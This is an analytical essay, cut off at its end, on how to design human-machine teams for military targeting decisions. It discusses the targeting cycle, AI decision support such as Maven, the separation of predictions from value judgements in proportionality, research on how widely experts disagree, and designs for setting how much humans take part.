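# Designing human-machine teams for value-based military decisions

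## Military decisions and the machines that support them

In military usage, human-machine integration is the design of tasks, displays, organisation and training so that people and machines make decisions together. Officers and engineers also call it human-machine teaming. The term covers both robots that move with infantry and software in a headquarters, but the software matters most for decisions about the use of force. It sifts sensor data, picks out possible targets, estimates what a weapon would do and lays out options for a commander. Armed forces buy this software partly because their sensors collect far more data than their staffs can read. They also hope that if machines take over the sensing, sorting and calculating, people will have more attention left for choices that no calculation can settle, such as how much danger to civilians to accept in an attack.

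In a value-based judgement, somebody decides how much each possible outcome matters and which risks are acceptable. Prediction fills in missing information from data, such as what an object in a satellite image is or how many people a blast would reach. Nearly every decision to attack involves both, and they are easiest to distinguish in a single case.

### One strike, from guidance to damage report

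Armed forces find, assess, approve and strike targets, then check the result. They repeat this process, called the targeting cycle, throughout a campaign. The American version, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), has six phases. In a hypothetical case, enemy drones keep hitting a port and seem to come from a warehouse on the edge of a town.

The joint force commander, who commands all the services' forces in the operation, opens the cycle by issuing guidance on priorities, the actions that units may take against targets, the criteria for identifying a target, and who may approve targets on the commander's behalf. Putting the port's safety ahead of cutting the enemy's fuel supply, for example, is clearly a value judgment. The identification criteria also involve a value judgment, though they look more technical, because a commander who accepts weaker proof that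 a building holds drones also accepts a greater chance of bombing a building that doesn't.

Target development comes next. The air, land and maritime commanders nominate targets, and the intelligence staff investigates what the warehouse holds, who works there and what the enemy would lose if it were destroyed. These are questions of fact, even if they are hard to answer. Defense One (2026), following an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes an intelligence directorate that uses satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. Civil affairs officers advise on protecting civilians, and a military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law and the rules of engagement. The commander, or a delegate, then approves a ranked list. To rank the warehouse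 above a radar station, someone has to predict what each strike would achieve and decide how much each achievement is worth.

In the capabilities analysis, a specialist called a weaponeer matches the target with a munition. Much of this is physics, but the right weapon also depends on the attacker's purpose. In an example from *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the attacker may want to put a building out of use temporarily, put it out of use permanently, or destroy what is inside. A small bomb might spare the houses next to the warehouse but leave half the drones intact, and weapons tables don't show how much risk to the houses is acceptable to destroy more of the drones.

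The commander's decision and the assignment of forces come next. Planners find an aircraft that can carry the weapon, a crew, tankers to refuel it and perhaps an escort. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that planners often cannot find the best match for every target and have to repeat the process. This is mostly scheduling. But if the only free aircraft carries a bigger bomb, the question about the houses has to be reconsidered, and a scheduler may not be the person who should answer it.

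The assigned unit then plans the mission in detail and carries it out. Facts can change by the minute during this stage. If a bus stops outside the warehouse, for example, whoever holds authority over the strike must find out who is on it and decide whether waiting is worth the chance of losing the target. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage. Whether the roof fell in and whether drone attacks dropped are matters of fact, but judging if the result is good enough to leave the site alone depends once more on the commander's priorities.

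The process described so far is deliberate targeting, which is used for targets that planners know about in advance. For American air strikes, it follows a 72-hour timetable. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during operations already under way, usually within the current 24-hour period. Planners face the same questions but have less time for each.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

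The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, binds the people in every phase. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects and to attack only the military targets. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions requires those who plan and carry out attacks to do everything feasible to avoid civilian harm and to base their decisions on information from all sources available to them.

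Proportionality openly depends on values, since "excessive" has no unit of measurement. Distinction depends on them too, because even if image-recognition software does the classifying, someone must decide how certain a classification has to be. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), planners who doubt whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action presume that it is not. The United States entered a reservation to that passage. Its officials denied that customary law contains any such presumption, and objected that one might demand more certainty than combat allows. Two allied staffs could therefore agree that there is a 70 per cent chance that a warehouse holds drones, yet disagree about whether to treat it as civilian.

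The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes this law, accepts that commanders may use software to inform such decisions. In its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, it says that people must make the legal determinations themselves and remain responsible for them.

### What makes software a decision support system

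An AI decision support system, or AI-DSS, is software that gathers data and offers detections, estimates or options to the person making a decision. Researchers have not agreed on a more precise definition. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe such a system by six functions, with examples mostly from American practice.

| Function | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Collects and connects many kinds of data and keeps them current | Imagery, sensor reports, weather, logistics records, social media |
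| Generate | Produces information that fits the user's role | For an officer in charge of artillery and missiles: likely threats, their priority, and the units best able to engage |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | A staff arranges steps to run in parallel, or strictly one after another |
| Automate | Carries out routine steps that follow a decision | Fire orders go to artillery units once a human has approved them |
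| Share | Passes information to other authorised users | Filters remove what an ally has no clearance to read |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing military systems | Staff no longer retype target data into the artillery control system |

Most of the table covers clerical work, such as retyping, that few people would miss. The "generate" row deserves more attention because an order of priority among threats reflects somebody's view of what matters. The "enable" row also raises a less obvious concern, because a staff that can redesign its own workflow could, in principle, move a legal or civilian-harm check from before a step to alongside it.

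Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define a decision support system as one that performs all six functions. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) include any software that describes a situation, predicts what may happen, or recommends an action. Their definition is more useful for questions of value, because a tool that only ranks targets can still shape a commander's choice.

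Once a person has activated an autonomous weapon, it identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its users decide in advance, in general terms, what kinds of target it may attack, and the weapon applies that decision to particular objects. With an AI-DSS, a person makes the decision about each particular object. Blanchard and Bruun point out that an autonomous weapon that misclassifies a civilian as a fighter will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by an AI-DSS leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The safety of an AI-DSS therefore depends heavily on whether its users can challenge, correct or ignore it.

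The line between supporting a decision and making it is sometimes thin. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which no one does. Something similar may be happening further down the chain of command. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026), written for the defence publisher Janes and based on conversations with representatives of the data company Palantir, describes an arrangement in which a human approves a target and the software then makes the whole connection from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet, so a person still made the decision but had little to base it on.

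### What a Maven operator sees and does

Palantir is also the main contractor for the Maven Smart System, the best-known American AI-DSS. The system came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The Center for Strategic and International Studies explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest public picture of it. Before Maven, analysts moved between disconnected systems and sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Maven puts those systems' feeds on one map. It drew on 179 data sources in 2024 at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East.

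The operator watches live satellite or drone video in which image-recognition models have put yellow boxes around possible targets. Analysts are supposed to check these labels. When the operator selects a box, the software ranks nearby aircraft and other weapons and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The operator picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensors. There should be an approval step before the strike. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of Maven's development with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, describes a digital workflow that carries a request from intelligence analysts to those who choose targets, then to the firing unit, and back to analysts for the damage assessment. Al-Monitor (2026) reports a demonstration in which a Pentagon official said that Maven "magically" turns a threat into such a workflow and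 presents a commander with options.

Time, distance and fuel are facts, but someone had to judge which measures to use and how much weight to give each in the ranking before the operator sat down. According to CSIS, Maven also brings information about civilian populations into the same interface. This helps, but displaying the information on a map does not make it a factor in the ranking.

Accounts differ on how much the newer language models in Maven do. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action (worked-out options for a military task). In Joshi's more modest account in Defense One, Claude, the Anthropic model that Palantir built into Maven, helps to synchronise other modules and does not directly recommend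 targets. The difference is large for the decision-maker, because someone given a course of action starts from an option instead of having to form one from data.

The published measures of results cover output and staffing. In the most quoted example, the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. This comparison measures how efficiently a staff finds and processes targets, but not how well anyone weighed the risk to civilians. CSIS's view that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of "judgment quality" is therefore an inference from the system's features.

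### The aim, and the doubt about it

General James Rainey wrote the foreword to *Human, Machine, War* (2025), edited by Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie, while he led US Army Futures Command. He argued that the goal is to "offload risk and work to machines", not to replace people. This would free people for what he thought they do best: exercising judgement, deciding when to use lethal force, and practising the art of command. The foreword gives his own opinion, not the Army's official position.

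However, relieving people of risk is different from relieving them of work. A robot that enters a building first reduces the physical risk to a soldier and need not change how anyone decides. Handing over analysis does change how people decide, because they base their decisions on it. The claim that this will free people for judgement is also a prediction about staffs and commanders, and it could be wrong. A headquarters that saves ten hours of analysis can use the time to deliberate over the warehouse and the houses beside it, or to consider forty more warehouses.

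In a second foreword to the same book, the strategist Lawrence Freedman writes, "Machines can tell you how to fight wars but not why." He thinks AI excels at narrow problems with plenty of information, such as working out where an incoming missile will land and which interceptor can reach it. It is less useful when commanders must set priorities among scarce resources, and it cannot settle what would count as victory. Freedman is mostly thinking of politics and grand purposes, but the warehouse example suggests that the question of why also matters in choices as specific as the size of a bomb.

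The British defence ministry argues that people and machines have complementary strengths. Machines can handle more data than people can attend to and suit problems that can be solved by analysis, while people cope better with uncertainty because they can use creativity, intuition and experience. In a working team, people supply the context, goals and constraints, and machines find patterns and generate recommendations. This comes close to Rainey's aim, because values enter through the goals and constraints. But much of the argument depends on comparing what people and machines do well, and such comparisons soon become outdated. Older versions credit people with reasoning from examples and machines with reasoning from rules, yet machine learning also generalises from examples. The case for leaving a value choice to a person therefore has to hold even if machines become better at estimating.

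Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That promise covers only the last step. In the warehouse case, values entered with the first guidance and again through the standard of proof, the ranking, the choice of bomb and the bus. Blanchard and Bruun think that AI-DSS so far do little to support the setting of overall goals, which leaves that part to people. Such systems are in use or close to it everywhere else in the cycle, and one that prioritises targets affects which targets its user looks at.

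Holland Michel and the ICRC worry that one complex system may merge several of these steps into a single output and leave a person only to approve or reject it. A commander who receives a target, weapon and aircraft as one package can approve all its trade-offs without examining any of them. Another commander might use the same software to get a better count of the people in the houses and an extra hour to think about them. The question is when machine help improves a value choice in this way, and when it replaces the choice or leaves too little room for it.

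## How a value judgement differs from a prediction

A machine can improve only the parts of a decision that it can supply, so it helps to separate those parts. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, use a scheme from business economics that divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Data are what people and sensors have recorded. Prediction and judgement mean the same as in the warehouse case, though the economists describe judgement as specifying the payoffs. Action carries out the choice and produces new data. Goldfarb and Lindsay match these four components to the four steps of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a similar sequence that officers already know. They concede that in a real organisation the steps overlap and feed back into one another.

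The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* uses rain as an example. A machine can predict whether it will rain, but a person has to decide whether the risk of getting wet justifies the bother of carrying an umbrella. Even if rain were certain, two people could differ over how much they mind getting wet.

Goldfarb and Lindsay mainly argue that human judgement becomes more valuable as machines make prediction easier. When the price of bread falls, people buy more butter because they use the two together. Similarly, an organisation that can predict easily will make more predictions, and each one requires somebody to decide what the possible outcomes are worth. They find the same pattern in military history. Guided weapons, for example, let smaller forces achieve what had required massed fire, but those forces then needed more elaborate command and control,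 which gave people more to do.

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that machine prediction makes human judgement more valuable. They agree with General Rainey that people matter for their judgement, but their argument does not support his hope that machines will free people to exercise it. "More valuable" here means more in demand, and demand for judgement can rise without the supply rising too. If a headquarters receives ten times as many predictions, and the same few officers are entitled to act on them, those officers can give less judgement to each. Goldfarb and Lindsay reason from economic theory and historical cases, and did not measure how long or how well any commander judged.

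Goldfarb and Lindsay also think that people can sometimes judge in advance. If an organisation can state exactly which action should follow from which finding, a machine can apply that one judgement to many cases. Some medical diagnoses lead straight to a treatment in this way. With diabetes or depression, the right treatment varies with the patient's needs, so a doctor has to judge each time. They consider this difference together with the supply of data.

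| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgement easy to define** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as in targeting errors |
| **Judgement difficult** | People and machines do best together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

Much of the targeting cycle seems to belong in the bottom row, and a strike can move between that row's two cells as the data get better or worse.

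### One decision in numbers

Decision theorists usually write the division between prediction and judgement as a formula for expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

Here *a* is an option, such as striking now, and *o* is one of its possible outcomes. p(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the commander chooses that option, and u(o), the utility, is how good or bad the outcome would be. An option's score is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its utility. A machine can estimate the probabilities from data, but the utilities have to come from people. Goldfarb and Lindsay call defining them the "consummate act of judgment". For the military, defining utilities means setting the objectives and the limits on pursuing them, such as the rules of engagement.

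A commander might have to choose between striking a rocket launcher in a residential street now and waiting until it drives off. Striking now gives a 0.9 chance of destroying it, with 3 expected civilian deaths. Waiting reduces the chance to 0.6, because the launcher may escape, but reduces expected deaths to 0.2. If each civilian death counts as −1 and destroying the launcher counts as V, then V is the number of civilian deaths whose prevention would be worth as much as destroying the launcher.

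- Strike now: 0.9V − 3
- Wait: 0.6V − 0.2

Striking now is better when 0.9V − 3 is greater than 0.6V − 0.2, which happens when V is greater than about 9.3. An officer who puts V at 5 scores striking now at 1.5 and waiting at 2.8, and so waits. With V at 20, the scores are 15 and 11.8, and the officer strikes. With V at 10, the scores are nearly tied at 6 and 5.8.

The machine has supplied four numbers and shown the break-even point. This helps, because few people could tell from the four numbers that the choice depends on whether the launcher is worth nine lives or ten. But nothing in the sensor data shows whether V, the launcher's value in lives, is above or below 9.3, so a person must supply V.

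The value judgement depends partly on a prediction. If the launcher would probably kill six people in a nearby town tonight, that number is an estimate that software might improve. Even with a perfect estimate, somebody would have to decide whether those six people count the same as the people in the street, and how much danger to civilians is acceptable to protect a soldier.

### The argument for integration

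With the terms separated, the case for human-machine integration becomes an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Facts and values can be separated.
2. Machines improve the facts.
3. People hold the relevant values.
4. Better facts therefore give choices that are truer to those values.

Each step can fail without the others failing, and different evidence bears on each.

### Separating facts from values

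Lawyers already try to separate prediction from value judgement. In a study of proportionality for the think tank Chatham House, Gillard (2018) treats the cause and foreseeability of civilian harm, the weight of that harm, and whether it is excessive as separate steps. Assessing foreseeability is largely prediction, while deciding how much the harm weighs and whether it is excessive requires judgement.

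There is some evidence that facts and values contribute separately to people's judgements. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* (2019) summarises an experiment by Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, who asked 331 practising lawyers and legal academics to assess a plan for a targeted killing. Each person read one of 16 versions, combining four levels of importance for the goal with four levels of harm to rights. This was a value question with no correct answer. Respondents rated a plan as more proportionate when its goal mattered more and when it did less harm, as the legal doctrine requires. But political "hawks" found a given plan proportionate 90.9 per cent of the time, centrists 78.1 per cent and "doves" 52.1 per cent, even with the most extreme respondents at both ends left out. The researchers found no sign that the facts affected hawks' and doves' judgements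 differently. The two groups seem to have started with different views of how acceptable such a plan was and adjusted them to the facts in similar ways, which is roughly what one would expect if facts and values contribute separately. The political comparison is a correlation, though, so it cannot show that politics caused the gap.

Prediction and value judgement are harder to separate in real systems. The threshold for labelling a vehicle a launcher involves a value judgement, as do the standard of proof for the warehouse and a decision to display deaths but not injuries. An essay published by CSIS predicts that the line between machines that analyse and people who decide will become increasingly blurred as forces come to depend on AI. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote in 2020 about machine learning as a better way to predict, which does not fully describe software that drafts whole courses of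 action. A model might even predict which V a certain commander would name, but predicting the commander's choice would not show that the number was right or that the commander had thought about it.

An analyst can therefore separate the value judgements in a decision from the predictions. Someone using the system can do this on screen only if the designers kept the two apart and showed where the values went in.

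### Is proportionality an exchange rate?

A harder objection is that values, though separate from facts, do not take the form of a number like V. This objection is persuasive partly because the example is so simple. An expectation of 0.2 deaths could mean a one-in-five chance of killing one person or a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing 20, and many people would not treat those as the same. A single fixed V cannot distinguish them, but the expected-utility formula can, because it allows the death of 20 people to be more than 20 times as bad as the death of one.

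Military advantage and civilian lives have no common unit. The legal test is what a reasonable person would think excessive, which the retired Marine colonel Aaron O'Connell described to New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) as a "pretty loose standard". Wright, who advised a division headquarters in Iraq on the law in 2007 and 2008, once asked a panel whether there was any consensus on what "excessive" meant. The answers ranged from damage that would "shock the conscience" to damage that was merely "unreasonable". The importance of a target also does not directly determine how many civilian deaths are permitted. Osama bin Laden was about as important a target as the United States had, and in 2011 it raided his house instead of bombing it, though the risk to civilians was probably not the only reason.

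The usual reply is that commanders still make the trade even if they refuse to name a rate. If the four numbers are right and nothing else matters, a commander who strikes now has acted as though V were above 9.3. This conclusion depends heavily on the second condition, which may not hold. The commander may have promised the street's residents a warning, or may think that some ways of killing people are wrong whatever they achieve.

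The break-even point is useful even to someone who rejects exchange rates. If a commander strikes on Tuesday, when the break-even point is 15, and waits on Wednesday, when it is 5 for a similar launcher, no single V explains both choices. Either the commander was inconsistent or the cases differed in a way not reflected in the numbers, and it is worth asking the commander which. It would be a mistake, though, to let the software treat the break-even point as settling whether to strike.

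### How far machines improve the facts

Whether machines improve the facts depends on the data. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines*, a review of the book behind the economists' scheme, describes AI as best suited to problems where the data are rich and people have good reason to trust the predictions. Data from one setting may also not apply to another. For example, records of how people drive electric cars would do little to help a machine predict how soldiers drive tanks on a battlefield.

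Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) warn in *Prediction and Judgment* that the two things AI needs most, good data and clear judgement, may be missing in war. The expected 3 deaths in the launcher example depend on how many people are in the street at that hour. A peacetime census might be a good guide to that number in a quiet town but a poor one in a town that half the population has fled.

An enemy also reacts. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect opponents to poison the data and adopt tactics that are new to the machine. They also expect efficient targeting to lead opponents to present targets that are more morally fraught. If the launcher's crew learns that software finds vehicles in open country within minutes, it has a reason to park beside a clinic. Better prediction would then give the commander a harder value choice. This is a forecast rather than a finding, but it is one more reason to doubt that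 good software will reduce the work of judging.

### What people decide without a machine

The premise that people hold the relevant values gets the least attention, perhaps because it sounds obvious. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020), published in the European Journal of International Law, reports the experiment that best tests it directly. The experiment used no AI, so its results show how people judge before any machine has advised them. The details below come from the team's summary, which the Israel Democracy Institute published a year before the article.

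The participants were 289 academic experts on the law or ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 Americans with no special knowledge. Everyone read about two planned attacks, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small airbase. Those who accepted that a target was legitimate could say that the attack must pose no risk to human life, that almost any risk was acceptable, that civilian deaths must not exceed a number they then gave, or that they had no reasoned answer. The researchers varied the order of the targets, whether people saw an irrelevant number beforehand, and whether the attack was in the future or the past, none of which should affect what is proportionate.

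The question was about values, so it had no correct answer and the researchers could not score accuracy. They looked at whether people agreed with one another, and whether their answers changed with the target's importance or with irrelevant details.

The experts handled the importance of the target well. Academics and officers mostly avoided the two extreme answers and allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the airbase, while the lay group gave almost the same range of answers for both. The academics were as easily swayed by irrelevant details as the lay people, but the researchers found no significant bias among the officers. The officers' result is encouraging, although a test on 234 people could miss a small effect.

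Agreement was poor everywhere. For the headquarters, the answers looked like this:

| Group | Median number of civilian deaths allowed | Gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Academic experts | 125 | 450 |
| Military officers | 50 | 183 |

Even between the 40th and 60th percentiles, the academics' answers differed by 100 deaths. The officers allowed fewer deaths and disagreed less, but their answers still varied widely. Their 25th percentile cannot be higher than their median of 50, so the officer at the 75th percentile must have allowed at least four and a half times as many deaths as the officer at the 25th. If the attack were certain to succeed, an officer's V for the headquarters would be the largest number of deaths that officer would accept. In the launcher case, an equally wide spread could put one officer's V at 5 and another's above 22, on opposite sides of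 the break-even point.

American academics and officers allowed more deaths than their counterparts from other countries and agreed less among themselves. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said of the missing exchange rate, "Nobody can actually say what this number should be, this coefficient."

Some of this disagreement may be about predictions rather than values. The scenarios gave no figure for the military value of the headquarters, so one officer may have assumed that its loss would end the war and another that the enemy would replace it within days. Better information could bring those predictions closer together. The respondents also answered alone, without a lawyer or colleague to argue with, and no one's life depended on their answers. A real staff might agree more, or it might just defer to its most senior member.

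Studies of the general public suggest that better information would not remove the disagreement. *Left-Right Ideological Differences in Moral Judgments* (Elad-Strenger, Statman and Kessler, 2025) reports six studies in Israel and the United States. People on the right accepted more civilian deaths than people on the left, whether the countries in the story were real or invented and whether or not participants imagined belonging to the attacking side. According to *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (Petrova, 2026), the researchers also asked how many deaths participants thought were unavoidable, to separate practical estimates from moral limits. In the last study, they showed participants data on what their own political camp supposedly accepted. This changed participants' beliefs about their camp but not their own limits. The participants do not approve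 strikes, but the result makes it less likely that such limits are guesses that people would drop on learning what others think.

Van Aaken's *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis* reports experiments in which professional judges showed very little sensitivity to how a case was worded. This suggests that training and experience can protect a proportionality judgement from irrelevant influences. However, the judges were deciding constitutional cases rather than air strikes, and proportionality in those cases means weighing a public interest against a right. Two judges can also both be unaffected by the wording and still reach opposite conclusions.

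Individual people do seem to hold values that bear on these choices, and officers apply theirs with some discipline. The experiment did not find a shared value that a whole military could be said to hold. Armed forces partly address this by assigning the judgement to particular people. According to round figures quoted by New Hampshire Public Radio, a major decides on an attack expected to kill 10 civilians, a colonel on one expected to kill 100, and a general on one expected to kill 1,000, with lawyers advising them. This determines whose V is used but not what V should be, so civilians' safety still depends somewhat on which major is on duty.

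Amichai Cohen, a legal scholar at the Israel Democracy Institute, concludes from the disagreement that the law should focus on the process before an attack and on investigating harm to civilians afterwards. A later philosophical article on the experiment, *In Bello Proportionality*, doubts that experts who disagree this widely can offer practical guidance, and turns to virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from good character. The test would then be whether the commander took civilian lives as seriously as a decent person would, not whether the commander found the right number. Under both proposals, the quality of the commander's attention matters more, and a machine could affect it even if all its estimates were correct.

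### Values that appear only in the case at hand

People may also not know what they value until they face a particular case. An officer may decide in a planning meeting that destroying a launcher is worth 12 civilian deaths, but then see drone video of a man pulling two children towards a cellar and find it absurd to accept that many.

The officer may have learned something that the planning figure ignored, such as that the people at risk were children who were nearly out of danger. Or the video may have distorted the officer's judgement, since children who weren't filmed count for just as much. Both happen, and it is hard for the officer to tell which has. The stray number's influence on the academics' answers suggests that people partly construct such figures when asked for them, which makes a figure set in a meeting look less authoritative too.

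Goldfarb and Lindsay's medical comparison suggests that when cases vary too much for anyone to specify the judgement beforehand, the machine should show its prediction to a person, who then judges. This is a reason not to write V permanently into the software. It also means that the officer needs to see more of the case than four numbers and have enough time to be troubled by it.

### From better facts to truer choices

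Even if the three premises hold well enough, the conclusion needs care, because better facts change only some choices. If the machine estimates 3 deaths and the correct figure is 5, the correction raises the break-even point from 9.3 to 16. An officer with V at 5 would wait under either estimate, and one with V at 30 would strike under either. The correction changes the choice only for an officer whose V lies between 9.3 and 16. With V at 12, for instance, striking now scores 5.8 on the corrected figure and waiting scores 7, so the correction keeps that officer from acting against their own values.

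This is the strongest form of the case for integration, and its arithmetic is sound within its limits. But even a large correction moved the break-even point by a factor of only 1.7, while the middle half of the officers in the experiment differed by a factor of at least 4.5. The comparison is loose because the two cases involve different targets, but when officers disagree that much, who decides may affect the outcome more than how good the estimates are.

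Choices that better reflect someone's values are also not always safer for civilians. If the error is reversed, the officer with V at 12 first believes that a strike would kill 5 people, then learns that the figure is 3. The officer now strikes instead of waiting, which is a better decision by the officer's own standard but raises expected deaths from 0.2 to 3. Expecting better information alone to reduce civilian harm therefore requires a further assumption about what commanders want.

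The conclusion also assumes that people go on weighing everything they care about once the machine has put numbers on part of it, but they may neglect the factors it hasn't measured. Deaths are only one kind of civilian harm, and Gillard deals separately with injury and with damage to civilian objects. The launcher calculation leaves out both, as well as residents' fear and the strike's effect on the town's trust in the force that carried it out.

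Measured factors could crowd out unmeasured ones in several ways. Numbers on a screen take up attention, especially late in a shift. An officer who overrides a favourable score because of an unease they can't quantify may struggle to defend the decision at a review, whereas one who followed the score can cite it. Software that ranks options by what it measures may also place an option with unmeasured merits too far down the list for anyone to look at it. Institutions can do this without any AI. If expected deaths determine who must approve a strike, one that would kill 100 people goes to a colonel, but one that would destroy 100 homes and kill nobody might be decided at the lowest level.

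Measuring more factors can partly solve this problem. Before anyone estimated civilian deaths, a commander could overlook civilians for the same reasons as any other unmeasured factor. The estimates made civilian lives part of the calculation. Injuries and damage to homes could be estimated too, though trust and fear probably could not, and each new number would make whatever remained unmeasured a little easier to forget.

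The objection rests more on reasoning than on evidence. The questions in the proportionality experiment covered only deaths, so it could not show whether a death count displaces other concerns. Researchers could test this at fairly low cost by giving two groups of officers the same case and showing only one group the machine's estimates. Half of each group would also learn a fact that has no number, such as a promise to the residents. If that fact changed fewer decisions among the officers who had seen the estimates, then the estimates would be reducing the weight officers gave it.

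## Who does what, and who answers for it

The timing of estimates and the other information on the screen may affect whether the estimates crowd out an officer's other concerns. Designers make both choices when they divide the work between people and machines. Four arrangements cover most of what armed forces use or propose, and real systems often mix them.

In the simplest arrangement, the machine filters and a person decides. Suppose drones photograph 5,000 vehicles in a day. Software scores each one for its resemblance to a rocket launcher and drops every vehicle below a decision threshold, the probability above which people treat a machine's output as good enough to act on. An analyst examines the 40 that remain and has full discretion over which to nominate for attack, but has no say over the other 4,960. Whoever set the threshold decided how many missed launchers the force would accept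 and how many farm lorries an analyst would have to rule out.

Alternatively, the software combines targets, weapons and timings, estimates what each combination would do, and presents a handful for the commander to choose from. This spares the staff much of the drafting.

Designers can also reverse the order, so that the person decides first and the machine criticises. An officer studies the case and records a choice with reasons. The software then looks for faults, such as a school missing from the plan, and the officer keeps the choice or changes it. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to design joint decision systems, lists a "provocateur" that challenges assumptions as one of the roles a machine can play. Because the officer records a view before seeing any advice, reviewers can later tell from the record whether the machine changed it.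 This approach takes longer, and some officers will defend their first answer out of pride.

In the last arrangement, the machine carries on by itself unless its confidence is low, when it stops for a person.

Officials usually sort such systems by where the human stands in relation to a "loop". According to *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025), a human in the loop must authorise force, a human on the loop has a limited time to veto it, and a system with the human off the loop attacks without human authorisation or a chance to veto. These terms describe the final moment and leave out the earlier steps. The analyst with 40 vehicles, the commander with a handful of options and the officer who decides first are all in the loop, yet they make very different decisions.

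### A machine that stops when it is unsure

*Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College, gives the fullest design for the last arrangement. The design is meant for a war against a major power, with thousands of targets a day. If an analyst must recheck every detection, a queue forms and targets escape or shoot first. The paper therefore proposes a controller that decides, for each target, how many steps a person has to verify.

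The controller takes two inputs, each from 0 to 100. One is the image classifier's confidence that it has found a target. The other is the risk tolerance that the commander sets with a dial. Nine rules turn these inputs into a level of human involvement. The paper's text gives the rules for two opposite corners and the centre of the table below, and the other six cells are illustrative.

| AI confidence | Low risk tolerance | Moderate risk tolerance | High risk tolerance |
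|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | Moderate involvement | Minimum | Minimum |
| **Moderate** | Maximum | Moderate involvement | Minimum |
| **Low** | Maximum | Maximum | Moderate involvement |

The controller uses fuzzy logic, which lets a value belong partly to two categories and so avoids sudden jumps at a boundary. In the paper's example, a dial setting of 33 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 as half moderate and half high. Four rules therefore apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Maximum involvement scores 1, moderate 0.5 and minimum 0. With the table above, the result is 0.25 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) = 0.5. A result below 0.25 means minimum involvement and one above 0.75 means maximum, so this target gets moderate involvement.

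If the commander turns the dial to 66 and nothing else changes, the result falls to 0.25 × (0.5 + 0 + 0 + 0) = 0.125, and the target gets the minimum level of human involvement. At the maximum level, a person verifies the output of every step. At the moderate level, a person steps in only if the classifier's confidence or the software's estimate of the danger to civilians and friendly troops fails to meet a strict standard. At the minimum level, the software does everything up to the final authorisation, which Lowrance and colleagues always reserve for a human.

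The dial lets a commander knowingly make a value judgement that would otherwise sit inside a classifier's settings, and the software could log who set it and when. But it has only one scale. Lowrance and colleagues expect a commander to be cautious in a dense city full of civilians and bolder when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops. If both situations occur at once, the commander has reason to turn the dial in both directions.

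Confidence is also an imperfect signal of when to stop. Lowrance and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on summer pictures of exposed vehicles will make mistakes with half-hidden vehicles in winter. Neural networks can also give high scores to things unlike anything in their training data. So the machine stops for cases where its confidence is low, which are not always the ones it gets wrong. A launcher it misses entirely gets no score, so the design relies on analysts who spot-check the raw images.

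Lowrance and colleagues justify skipping the early checks partly by pointing to the final human decision. But at the minimum level, the officer who makes that decision is also the first person to look at the target. To prevent a new queue from forming there, they would let several officers at different headquarters authorise strikes. Since officers disagree so widely about acceptable deaths, approval could then depend on which headquarters had time to look. Lowrance and colleagues propose experiments with the controller but report none, so nobody yet knows whether it would make targeting faster or safer.

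### Centaurs and minotaurs

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst and former soldier, popularised the "centaur" as an image for human-machine military teams. He took it from a form of chess in which a person and a computer play as partners. The human directs the machine and, in Scharre's account, also serves as the moral agent and as the fail-safe if the machine goes wrong.

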